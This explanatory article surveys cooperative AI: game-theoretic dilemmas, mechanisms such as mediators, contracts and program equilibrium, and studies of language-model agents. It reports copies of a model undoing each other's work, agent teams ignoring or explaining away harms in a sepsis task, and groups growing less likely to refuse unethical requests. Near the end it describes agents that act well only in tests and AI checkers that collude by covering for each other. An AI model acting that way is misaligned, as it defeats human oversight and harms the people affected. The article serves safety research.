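# Cooperative AI: how failures of cooperation among AI agents and AI developers are studied, and which mechanisms help

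## What it means for agents to fail to cooperate

Cooperative AI is the study of how agents with different goals, information or owners can reach outcomes that are better for all of them, and why they often fail to. An agent is anything that makes decisions in an interaction, such as a program, a language model that uses software tools, a person, a company or a state. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

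Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of one language model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling the copies about one another. The copies mistook each other for saboteurs and began undoing each other's work, although each instruction was harmless by itself.

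### Temptation: the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It describes an interaction by its players (the agents), the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome, which is a number that rises with how much the player prefers that outcome. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor holds two robbers apart and makes confessing the better deal for each, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. Keeping silent counts as cooperating (with the other robber) and confessing as defecting. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, test language models on a version with these payoffs, A's first:

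| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A one unit more either way, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation, and because the game is symmetric, the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The whole table follows from a simple rule. Each player starts with 1, and a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, which raises their combined total by 1.

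Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Each player in this game gains 1 by defecting rather than cooperating, whatever the other does. Behaviour can settle at an equilibrium even if it is bad for everyone. This game is an example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate.

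The players do not have to be selfish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) points out, the payoffs can stand for any goals, so two charities that compete for the same donors can face the dilemma as easily as two robbers. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better. When Tewolde and colleagues had six current language models play single rounds of this game and three other social dilemmas, the models defected throughout, as the theory predicts.

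### Trust: the stag hunt

Agents can also fail to cooperate when nobody is tempted to cheat. The philosopher Brian Skyrms makes the case for studying this kind of failure through a story from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs in Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, are these:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
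| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who deserts a loyal partner gets 3 instead of 4. So is hunting hare separately, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. A's best choice therefore depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* to A on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. Two hunters who each think the odds are even will both hunt hare and get 3, although both would prefer to hunt stag together and get 4.

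Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If a hunt needs ten people and each of the other nine turns up independently with the same probability, joining is worth the risk only if that probability exceeds about 97 per cent.

The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, good evidence that B will cooperate is enough reason for A to cooperate too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by defecting even when B cooperates, so cooperation won't be stable until the payoffs or the rules change. Skyrms shows that repeating a prisoner's dilemma, with a high enough chance of another round, can give it the structure of a stag hunt. The players then no longer gain by defecting against a cooperator, but they still need to trust each other.

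### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals are shared or compatible. Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone keeps to the same side, but two drivers with different habits can collide though neither wants to. The stag hunters who both settle for hare are a looser example, because Hammond and colleagues mainly mean agents with identical preferences, and the hunters' payoffs differ when one of them deserts.

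Conflict is failure to cooperate by agents whose goals differ. It covers any outcome that the agents could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off, so mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is conflict even without a fight. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant does it, the restaurants are fully booked while their tables sit empty.

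Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms others or that their principals do not want. For example, two petrol stations can cooperate by both keeping their prices high. They face a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. Drivers are better off when the stations defect, because they pay less for petrol.

More cooperation is therefore not always the goal, and a mechanism that helps agents keep their agreements will also help a cartel. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, sees a similar tension in training, because teaching agents to work as a team may make them more willing to collude, while teaching them to compete may make them exploitative. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating, but they warn that conflict and collusion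 could get worse as AI advances, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

They also name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries (some agents know things others do not), network effects (small changes in the agents or their connections alter how the whole group behaves), selection pressures (training or competition favours bad behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents adapt to one another in feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security (groups of agents create new methods and targets of attack).

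### Why well-behaved agents can make a badly behaved group

Most safety research on AI concerns one system at a time, but agents that each behave well can still produce bad outcomes together. In a prisoner's dilemma where two agents do exactly what their principals want and the payoffs are the principals' own, both agents defect and both principals lose. There is no limit to how much they can lose. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1,000 and the payoff for a lone defector to 1,001 still leaves each principal with 1. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) gives the general result that principals can do arbitrarily badly in a game's only Nash equilibrium even when each has perfect control of its agent.

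If every agent tried to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, some failures of cooperation would disappear, but others would remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sum is 4 if both agents cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is best whatever the other agent does. In the stag hunt, the sum is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently, so an agent that expects the other to hunt hare should still hunt hare. Such agents are no longer tempted to defect, but each must still trust the other to hunt stag. Many principals also would not want an agent that gives up their payoffs to benefit strangers.

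A team of agents can perform worse than a single agent even when the whole team works for one principal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine agents running on the same model to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The task set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, and no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With the much weaker Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models.

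Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and when they noticed a harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) finds the same pattern in consultancy and software tasks and offers another reason. A single agent sometimes refuses an unethical request, but in a group other agents improve on the first draft, and the agent that collects the results is then less likely to refuse.

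Anderson makes the general point that a group may lack a property all its members have, and may have a property none of them has.

### Where the field came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first known prisoner's dilemma experiment in early 1950, with two of their colleagues as players. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments between computer programs, for which entrants submitted strategies for playing the game repeatedly. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit for tat later finished fourteenth out of fifty in a close replica of Axelrod's tournament, one of several tournaments that marked twenty years since his book on the subject.

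Later researchers studying groups of AI agents focused more on teams with a common goal or on pure competition, and less on the mixed cases in between. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed treating cooperation as its own field. They deliberately limited it to AI research that helps individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They consider the most important abilities to be understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions. They also caution that agents can use many of these abilities to exclude or coerce.

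Their paper accompanied a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The Foundation aims to support work that advances cooperation more than deception or manipulation. It published the 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

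### Companies as players

Dafoe and colleagues stress that cooperation problems arise between organisations and between states as well as between people or machines. For example, two companies developing AI might each have to choose between hurrying and taking care. If each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, but both would prefer both taking care to both hurrying, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances alone will not slow them down. If each would take care provided that the other did, they are in a stag hunt, and a reliable way to check on each other might be enough. Developers could also collude, using an agreement to go slowly for the sake of safety to avoid competing with each other.

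### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Game theory takes the players, actions and payoffs as given and works out which outcomes are stable. Its results are certain if those assumptions hold, but which game the real companies are playing is a question of fact that can't be settled mathematically.

Controlled experiments show what particular agents do in a particular set-up, and what changes when the experimenter alters one thing. Their results are easy to overinterpret. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues played a hundred rounds in a row without settling into constant defection, which seemed to count against the idea of equilibrium. John Nash, the mathematician who had introduced that idea, replied that their play in a hundred-round game did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Results from experiments with language models need to be read with the same care, because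 a different model or task can change them a great deal, as happened with the sepsis teams.

Observing deployed agents, markets and companies can show whether a failure has happened outside the laboratory and how much damage it did, but it is harder to establish causes this way. Nobody assigned pricing software to petrol stations at random, so the stations that adopted it may have already differed from the rest. Observations of advanced AI agents were also scarce until recently. Only three of the thirteen case studies that Hammond and colleagues present are historical events, and none of those three involves a language model. By August 2026, Anderson could discuss three incidents from the past year involving language models. Nobody can rerun the competition between companies with one rule changed, so evidence about it has to come from models, laboratory games played by people and programs,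 and the record of what the companies have agreed and done.

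## Theory: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A cooperation mechanism is a change to an interaction that makes cooperation a stable choice for self-interested agents. Tewolde and colleagues study four: repeating the game, giving agents a reputation, letting a mediator act for them, and letting them sign contracts. All four leave every agent free to behave as it would have without the mechanism, and none adds payoffs from outside the game. A subsidy for cooperators would therefore not count.

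Talk alone doesn't remove the incentive to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent then gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Nonbinding promises don't change this, and neither does a third party that only recommends moves. Binding A to cooperate before B moves doesn't help either, because B will then defect and get 3, so A's move has to depend on B's.

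### Repetition

Suppose A and B play the game repeatedly and can see each other's past moves. After each round, another follows with probability *δ*. Each player uses a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

If A keeps to this strategy, it gets 2 in every round. If A defects now, it gets 3 in this round. B then defects in all later rounds, so the best A can do is to defect as well and get 1. Weighting each future round by the chance that play reaches it gives:

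- cooperating: 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*)
- defecting: 3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *δ* is at least one half, because a defector gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round. When *δ* is exactly one half, there is one later round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel. The calculation is the same in every round, so A cannot do better by waiting and defecting later.

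With other payoffs, the threshold is the gain from one defection divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round. If a player gets 1,000 from mutual cooperation, 1,001 from defecting alone and 1 from mutual defection, a one-in-a-thousand chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation.

The threat to defect forever must also be believable, and it is, because once both agents expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. This makes grim trigger a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the strategies remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play and so don't rely on empty threats. Tit for tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournament, fails this stricter test when *δ* is above one half. If B defects once and both agents then follow tit for tat, they take turns retaliating, and each alternates between getting 3 and 0. A would do better to overlook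 the defection and go back to getting 2 every round. The drawback of grim trigger is that a single mistake or misread move ends cooperation for good.

The agents must also not know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round because they could not be punished later. Nothing would then deter them from defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

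Direct reciprocity is cooperation that depends on how the same partner will respond later. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because the idea circulated among them before anyone published a proof. In their general form, these theorems show that if agents are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as each agent gets more than it could secure by itself. Some of those patterns are unfair. Suppose that A defects in every third round while B always cooperates, and that both will defect forever if either departs from this pattern. A then averages about 2.33 per round and B about 1.33. If *δ* is above roughly 0.83, B does best to keep cooperating, because permanent defection would give it only 1 per round.

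### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice cannot punish each other directly. They can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity if each agent's next partner knows how it treated the last one, for example through gossip or public reviews.

How well reputation works depends on what the record contains. First-order information covers only an agent's past actions. Higher-order information also covers whom the agent was facing, how those partners had behaved before that, and so on.

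A simple rule illustrates the problem with first-order information. Under this rule, an agent cooperates with a partner that cooperated in its last round and defects against any other. When A meets a defector, the rule requires A to defect. But cooperating lowers A's payoff by only 1, and a clean record gains A 2 from its next partner if there is another round. If *δ* is above one half, A therefore prefers to cooperate with everyone, including defectors. Nobody then punishes defectors, so agents lose nothing by defecting. (If *δ* is below one half, the expected gain from a clean record is smaller than the loss from cooperating, and A defects against everyone.) An agent that always cooperates in this way is a second-order free rider, since it benefits when other agents punish defectors but never punishes them itself.

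Punishers therefore need a reward, which means their next partners must treat a justified defection as favourably as cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues achieve this with a rule from the economist Robert Sugden. Every agent starts with a good label and loses it only by defecting against a partner whose label is good. Good agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. An agent that punishes a bad partner keeps its label, and it also keeps the payoff it would have given up by cooperating. An agent that defects against a good partner gains 1 in that round but then gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round, so the threshold is again one half.

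This rule requires a lot of information. To tell whether B's defection was justified, A has to know whether B's partner was good, which depends on whom that partner had faced earlier. Tewolde and colleagues prove only that, with first-order information alone, cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, so the threats that sustain it may be empty. A reputation system also requires every future partner to judge each dispute correctly, whereas two agents that play each other repeatedly have to settle only their own disputes.

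### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that follows a publicly known rule and makes decisions for agents that choose to delegate to it. It cannot force anyone to take part. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) developed the theory of what agents can achieve with a mediator.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a lone delegator. Delegating becomes a third action, and the payoffs, A's first, are these:

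| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's first and last rows show that if B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If B does anything else, A gets the same from either choice. A never loses by delegating, so it needs to trust only the mediator, not B. It also doesn't need to expect to interact with B again, since the mechanism works in a single round.

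Mutual delegation is a mediated equilibrium because everyone hands over the decision and no agent gains by taking it back. "Strong" in Monderer and Tennenholtz's title means that no group of agents gains by leaving together either. Mutual delegation meets that condition here, because any outcome that gives one agent more than 2 gives the other 0.

In larger groups, the mediator may have to be strict and cooperate only when every agent delegates to it. In one example, three agents each start with 1 unit and may contribute it to a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. Each agent ends with 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if none do. A lenient mediator might contribute for two delegators even when the third agent holds out. The delegators would then end with 1 each, no better than if nobody had contributed, while the hold-out would end with 2, so every agent would want to be the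 hold-out. Under a strict mediator, a hold-out gets 1 instead of 1.5, but one stubborn or confused agent can stop the other two from cooperating.

Navigation software works somewhat like a mediator when drivers let it choose their routes and it plans all the routes together. Programs that can read one another's code before acting can achieve similar conditional cooperation without a third party.

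### Contracts

A contract is an enforceable agreement that attaches payments between agents to what they do. Suppose that A and B agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. If both defect, the payments cancel. The game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperation strictly dominates defection. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, because an agent would otherwise gain 1 by defecting. A payment of 2 also equals the harm that a defector does to the other agent, so the defector compensates that agent in full. If both cooperate, neither pays.

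The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will find a deal that removes such harms. Contracts can also produce outcomes that the other three mechanisms cannot, because they can compensate an agent that would otherwise lose by cooperating.

### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues bring the four arguments together in one theorem. It applies to any game in which a finite number of players each choose one action simultaneously. If *s*\* is a Nash equilibrium of the game, and *a* is a combination of actions that gives every player strictly more than *s*\* does, then the payoffs of *a* are achievable in a subgame-perfect equilibrium once the players have one of the mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, *s*\* is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation. The result holds for mediators and contracts without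 further conditions, but for repetition, and for reputation with higher-order information, the chance of another round must be high enough.

The proof generalises grim trigger. Players follow *a* as long as everyone complies, and switch to *s*\* if anyone deviates. The threat is credible because *s*\* is an equilibrium, and it deters because every player prefers *a*. Under repetition, a player that deviates gains a fixed amount once and then loses the difference between *a* and *s*\* in every later round. As *δ* approaches 1, the expected loss grows without limit and outweighs any gain. The reputation proof uses the same argument, with players labelled good or bad. A mediator plays *a* if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the delegators' part of *s*\*. Under the contract, each player that carries out its part of *a* receives a large payment from every other player, so the payments cancel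 if everyone complies.

In this model, the players also choose the mediator's rule or the contract. Each player proposes one, and all of them vote. A winning mediator acts only for the players who delegate to it, and a winning contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. The proof extends the same threat to this stage. Players approve only the proposal that leads to *a*, and they expect everyone to fall back on *s*\* if a different one wins.

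The result assumes that players know the payoffs and see every past move correctly. If they see only the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker claim that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with a memory of three rounds and *δ* at 0.8, a defector still ends up worse off, gaining 1 and then losing about 1.95 over three rounds of punishment.

### Why agents may still defect

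The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but universal defection also remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under every mechanism it covers. If B is going to defect in every round, A's best reply is to do the same. If B ignores the mediator, A gains nothing by delegating to it, and if B rejects every contract, A's signature has no effect. When Tewolde and colleagues tested the mechanisms on language models, some worked far better than others, which the theorem does not predict.

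The mechanisms differ in how much an agent risks by trying for the better equilibrium. Delegating to the mediator never leaves A worse off than defecting, but under repetition A has to take a risk, as a stag hunter does. Suppose A thinks that B either plays grim trigger or always defects. If B always defects, cooperating first leaves A 1 worse off than defecting. If B plays grim trigger and *δ* is 0.8, cooperating leaves A 3 better off, so A should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that B plays grim trigger. If *δ* were 0.5, A would have to be certain. A longer expected future therefore makes punishment more severe and also reduces how much trust the agents need.

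*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024) analyses games in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or refuse. If the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total payoff, which rules out the bad equilibrium. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A can propose that defectors pay 2 and that B also pays A a fee of 0.99 whatever happens. B accepts, because both will then cooperate and B will get 1.01, rather than the 1 it would get if it refused and both defected. A gets 2.99, so it has no reason to settle for mutual defection. This contract gives A nearly the whole gain from cooperation, and in equilibrium the proposer takes all of it.

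### Promises that backfire

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, show that letting every agent make binding promises of payment, which might seem fairer, can fail even when promises cost nothing to make and everyone is sure to keep them.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma about paying for something that both agents will use. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. Each agent could promise the other 2 for contributing, which would make contributing as good as not contributing, so that mutual contribution would be an equilibrium. But if B makes this promise, A does better by instead offering B slightly more than 1 for each contribution that either of them makes. It is then best for A not to contribute and for B to contribute, and A ends up with almost 3. B could do the same to A. Each agent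 can secure almost 3 through its own promises, but together they can earn at most 4, so no set of promises that leads both to contribute is stable.

Tewolde and colleagues cite this as a failure in the prisoner's dilemma generally, but whether it fails depends on the payoffs. In their version, A can defect and pay B slightly more than 1 to cooperate, but this leaves A with just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie show that promises can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator 0.

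Promises to pay are also harder to cancel when there is a third agent. With two agents, A might promise to pay B a large sum if A defects, to show that it won't. B can undo this by promising to pay the same sum back. If A promises the sum to each of two other agents, either of them would have to pay back twice what it receives to cancel A's commitment. Jackson and Wilkie find that with three or more agents, promises can support any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than some equilibrium of the original game. The third agent can be a bystander that only holds the deposits.

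Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, offer a remedy that needs no third agent. The agents promise payments to each other in small, capped steps, and continue after each step only if everyone agrees. In one example, two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3. If they choose differently, each gets −2. The total is highest when both choose B, but the second agent needs compensation. In a single round of promises, the first agent would offer only 1, just enough to stop the second from switching to A once the first has chosen B. The second agent would then end with −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both choose A.

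With a cap of 1 per step, the first agent can make six promises of 1 unit each, all payable only if both choose B. The final payoffs are then 4 and 3. If the first agent stops early, both choose A and get 0. The cap keeps this threat credible because no single step is large enough to make an agent want to leave the equilibrium in which both choose A. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the procedure can reach any division of the highest total payoff that leaves everyone better off than the original equilibrium.

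Agents may not find such an arrangement, because many divisions are possible and each agent prefers a different one. One suggestion is a default, such as an equal split of the gain, for cases where the agents have not agreed on anything else.

### Enforcement and collusion

Contracts and mediators replace part of the cooperation problem with problems of enforcement and trust. A contract works only if someone can see what the agents did and make them pay what they owe. Jackson and Wilkie mention courts, deposits with a third party, and reputation as ways to enforce promises. A contract enforced by reputation has the same weaknesses as reputation. A mediator must keep to its rule after the agents have handed over their decisions. If B could bribe the mediator's operator to cooperate for A and defect for B, delegating would no longer be safe for A. Repetition needs no enforcer, which matters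 most for agents with no court above them, as is largely true of states.

Payments also have to be possible. Tewolde and colleagues point out that someone who gives away an item of sentimental value may lose far more than the recipient gains. This is a serious problem when one agent has to compensate another for cooperating, as in Geffner and colleagues' example. It matters less for a contract that only penalises defection, because the payer's loss is what deters defection, and cooperators never pay the penalty.

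All four mechanisms can also sustain collusion, because an outcome counts as better in the theorem if every player prefers it, even if it harms others. Jackson and Wilkie consider two firms that sell the same product to customers who all buy from the cheaper one. Without promises, competition drives the firms' profits to zero. Suppose each firm promises to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts the monopoly price. Undercutting then gains a firm at most the half it must pay out, so the high price becomes stable. In a related model, where firms choose how much to produce, the same kind of promise fails to sustain collusion, which Jackson and Wilkie note is good for society. A court can refuse to enforce a cartel's promises, but firms that meet in the same market every day can also keep prices high through repetition, without a contract for a court to strike down.

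## Theory: agents that can read or predict one another

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts work for people as well as for machines, but software can also show another agent the exact procedure it will use to decide, which people cannot do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz built a theory on this ability in 2004. In his version of a game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

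In a simple one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with a payoff of 1, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other player's program has code identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If player B submits this program, player A gets 2 by submitting it too. Any other program gets A at most 1, because B's program then defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, without a mediator or a court.

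The same trick supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem much like the one for repeated games. It says that an equilibrium can give the players any payoffs their strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes are again unfair. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a game theorist, gives an example in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, the first player gets 2.4 on average and the second gets 1.2, which is still more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

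Programs that look for exact copies of themselves are fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs defect against each other if they differ by a space or a comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Programmers can agree on a text beforehand, but those who work separately will almost never write the same one. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, however it is written.

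### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

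Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try this question, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

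1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. From a proof of S, one can derive a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and a proof that the second does.
3. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, because that is how its code works.
4. So if there is a proof of S, then S is true. This follows from the code alone, so the formal system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

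The two programs can be written in different languages and even use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues assumed an unlimited proof search, which no real computer can run. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two programs that search only for proofs up to a set length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

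The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions swapped, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

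FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

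### Cooperation by simulation

A more obvious approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple fix in *Robust program equilibrium*. The program cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies it.

Suppose both players submit this program with *ε* at 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain averages 20 runs and exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). The last program in the chain cooperates without running another simulation, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

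To see why the program is hard to exploit, suppose A submits it and B submits a program that cooperates with it with probability *q*. A then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*, and B's average payoff is:

1 − *q* + 2[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*] = 1 + 2*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*q*

If *ε* is below one half, B's expected payoff rises with *q*, so B does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. If *ε* is 0.05, a B that always defects gets only 1.10, and A gets 0.95, which is 0.05 less than A would have got by defecting too.

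Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game in which another round follows with probability 1 − *ε*, except that nobody has to play the earlier rounds. Requiring *ε* to be below one half is therefore equivalent to the familiar condition that the chance of another round be above one half.

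The method is harder to use with three players, because each program must simulate two others. Each run then starts 2 − 2*ε* new runs on average, which is more than one if *ε* is below one half, so the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program gets a shortened list, so the process must stop. With this shared list, simulation can achieve nearly all the outcomes covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They also prove that simulation cannot achieve all of those outcomes without the shared list.

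### Partial transparency and collusion

Agents often have only partial knowledge of each other. Oesterheld points out that this is true of institutions. One government can read another's constitution and laws, but these don't determine everything the other will do. In an earlier model, from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), agents cooperate according to how similar their programs are. Duclaux and colleagues treat the general case, in which each program receives a probability for each program it might be facing.

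Duclaux and colleagues prove two results about equilibria in which players don't randomise. First, any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so mutual defection remains possible. Second, if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. Information about an agent therefore helps only if it reveals how the agent will behave. They give the example of testing. If an agent can distinguish tests from real use, it can cooperate in every test and defect afterwards, so its test results give others no reason to cooperate.

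They computed the equilibria for a set of eight programs and found that more transparency brought more cooperation, but they did not prove that this holds in general. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes. Each program also had a caution level, the minimum probability it required that the other program was one it would cooperate with. At a caution level of 0.8, all equilibria were mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every population reached full cooperation in simulations of replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more become more common. At a caution level of 0.5, transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

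These figures apply only to those eight programs, and they depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a danger because some safety methods use one AI agent to check another. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both would prefer that neither reports than that both do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means covering for each other. Designers of such checks may therefore want to limit what the agents can learn about one another.

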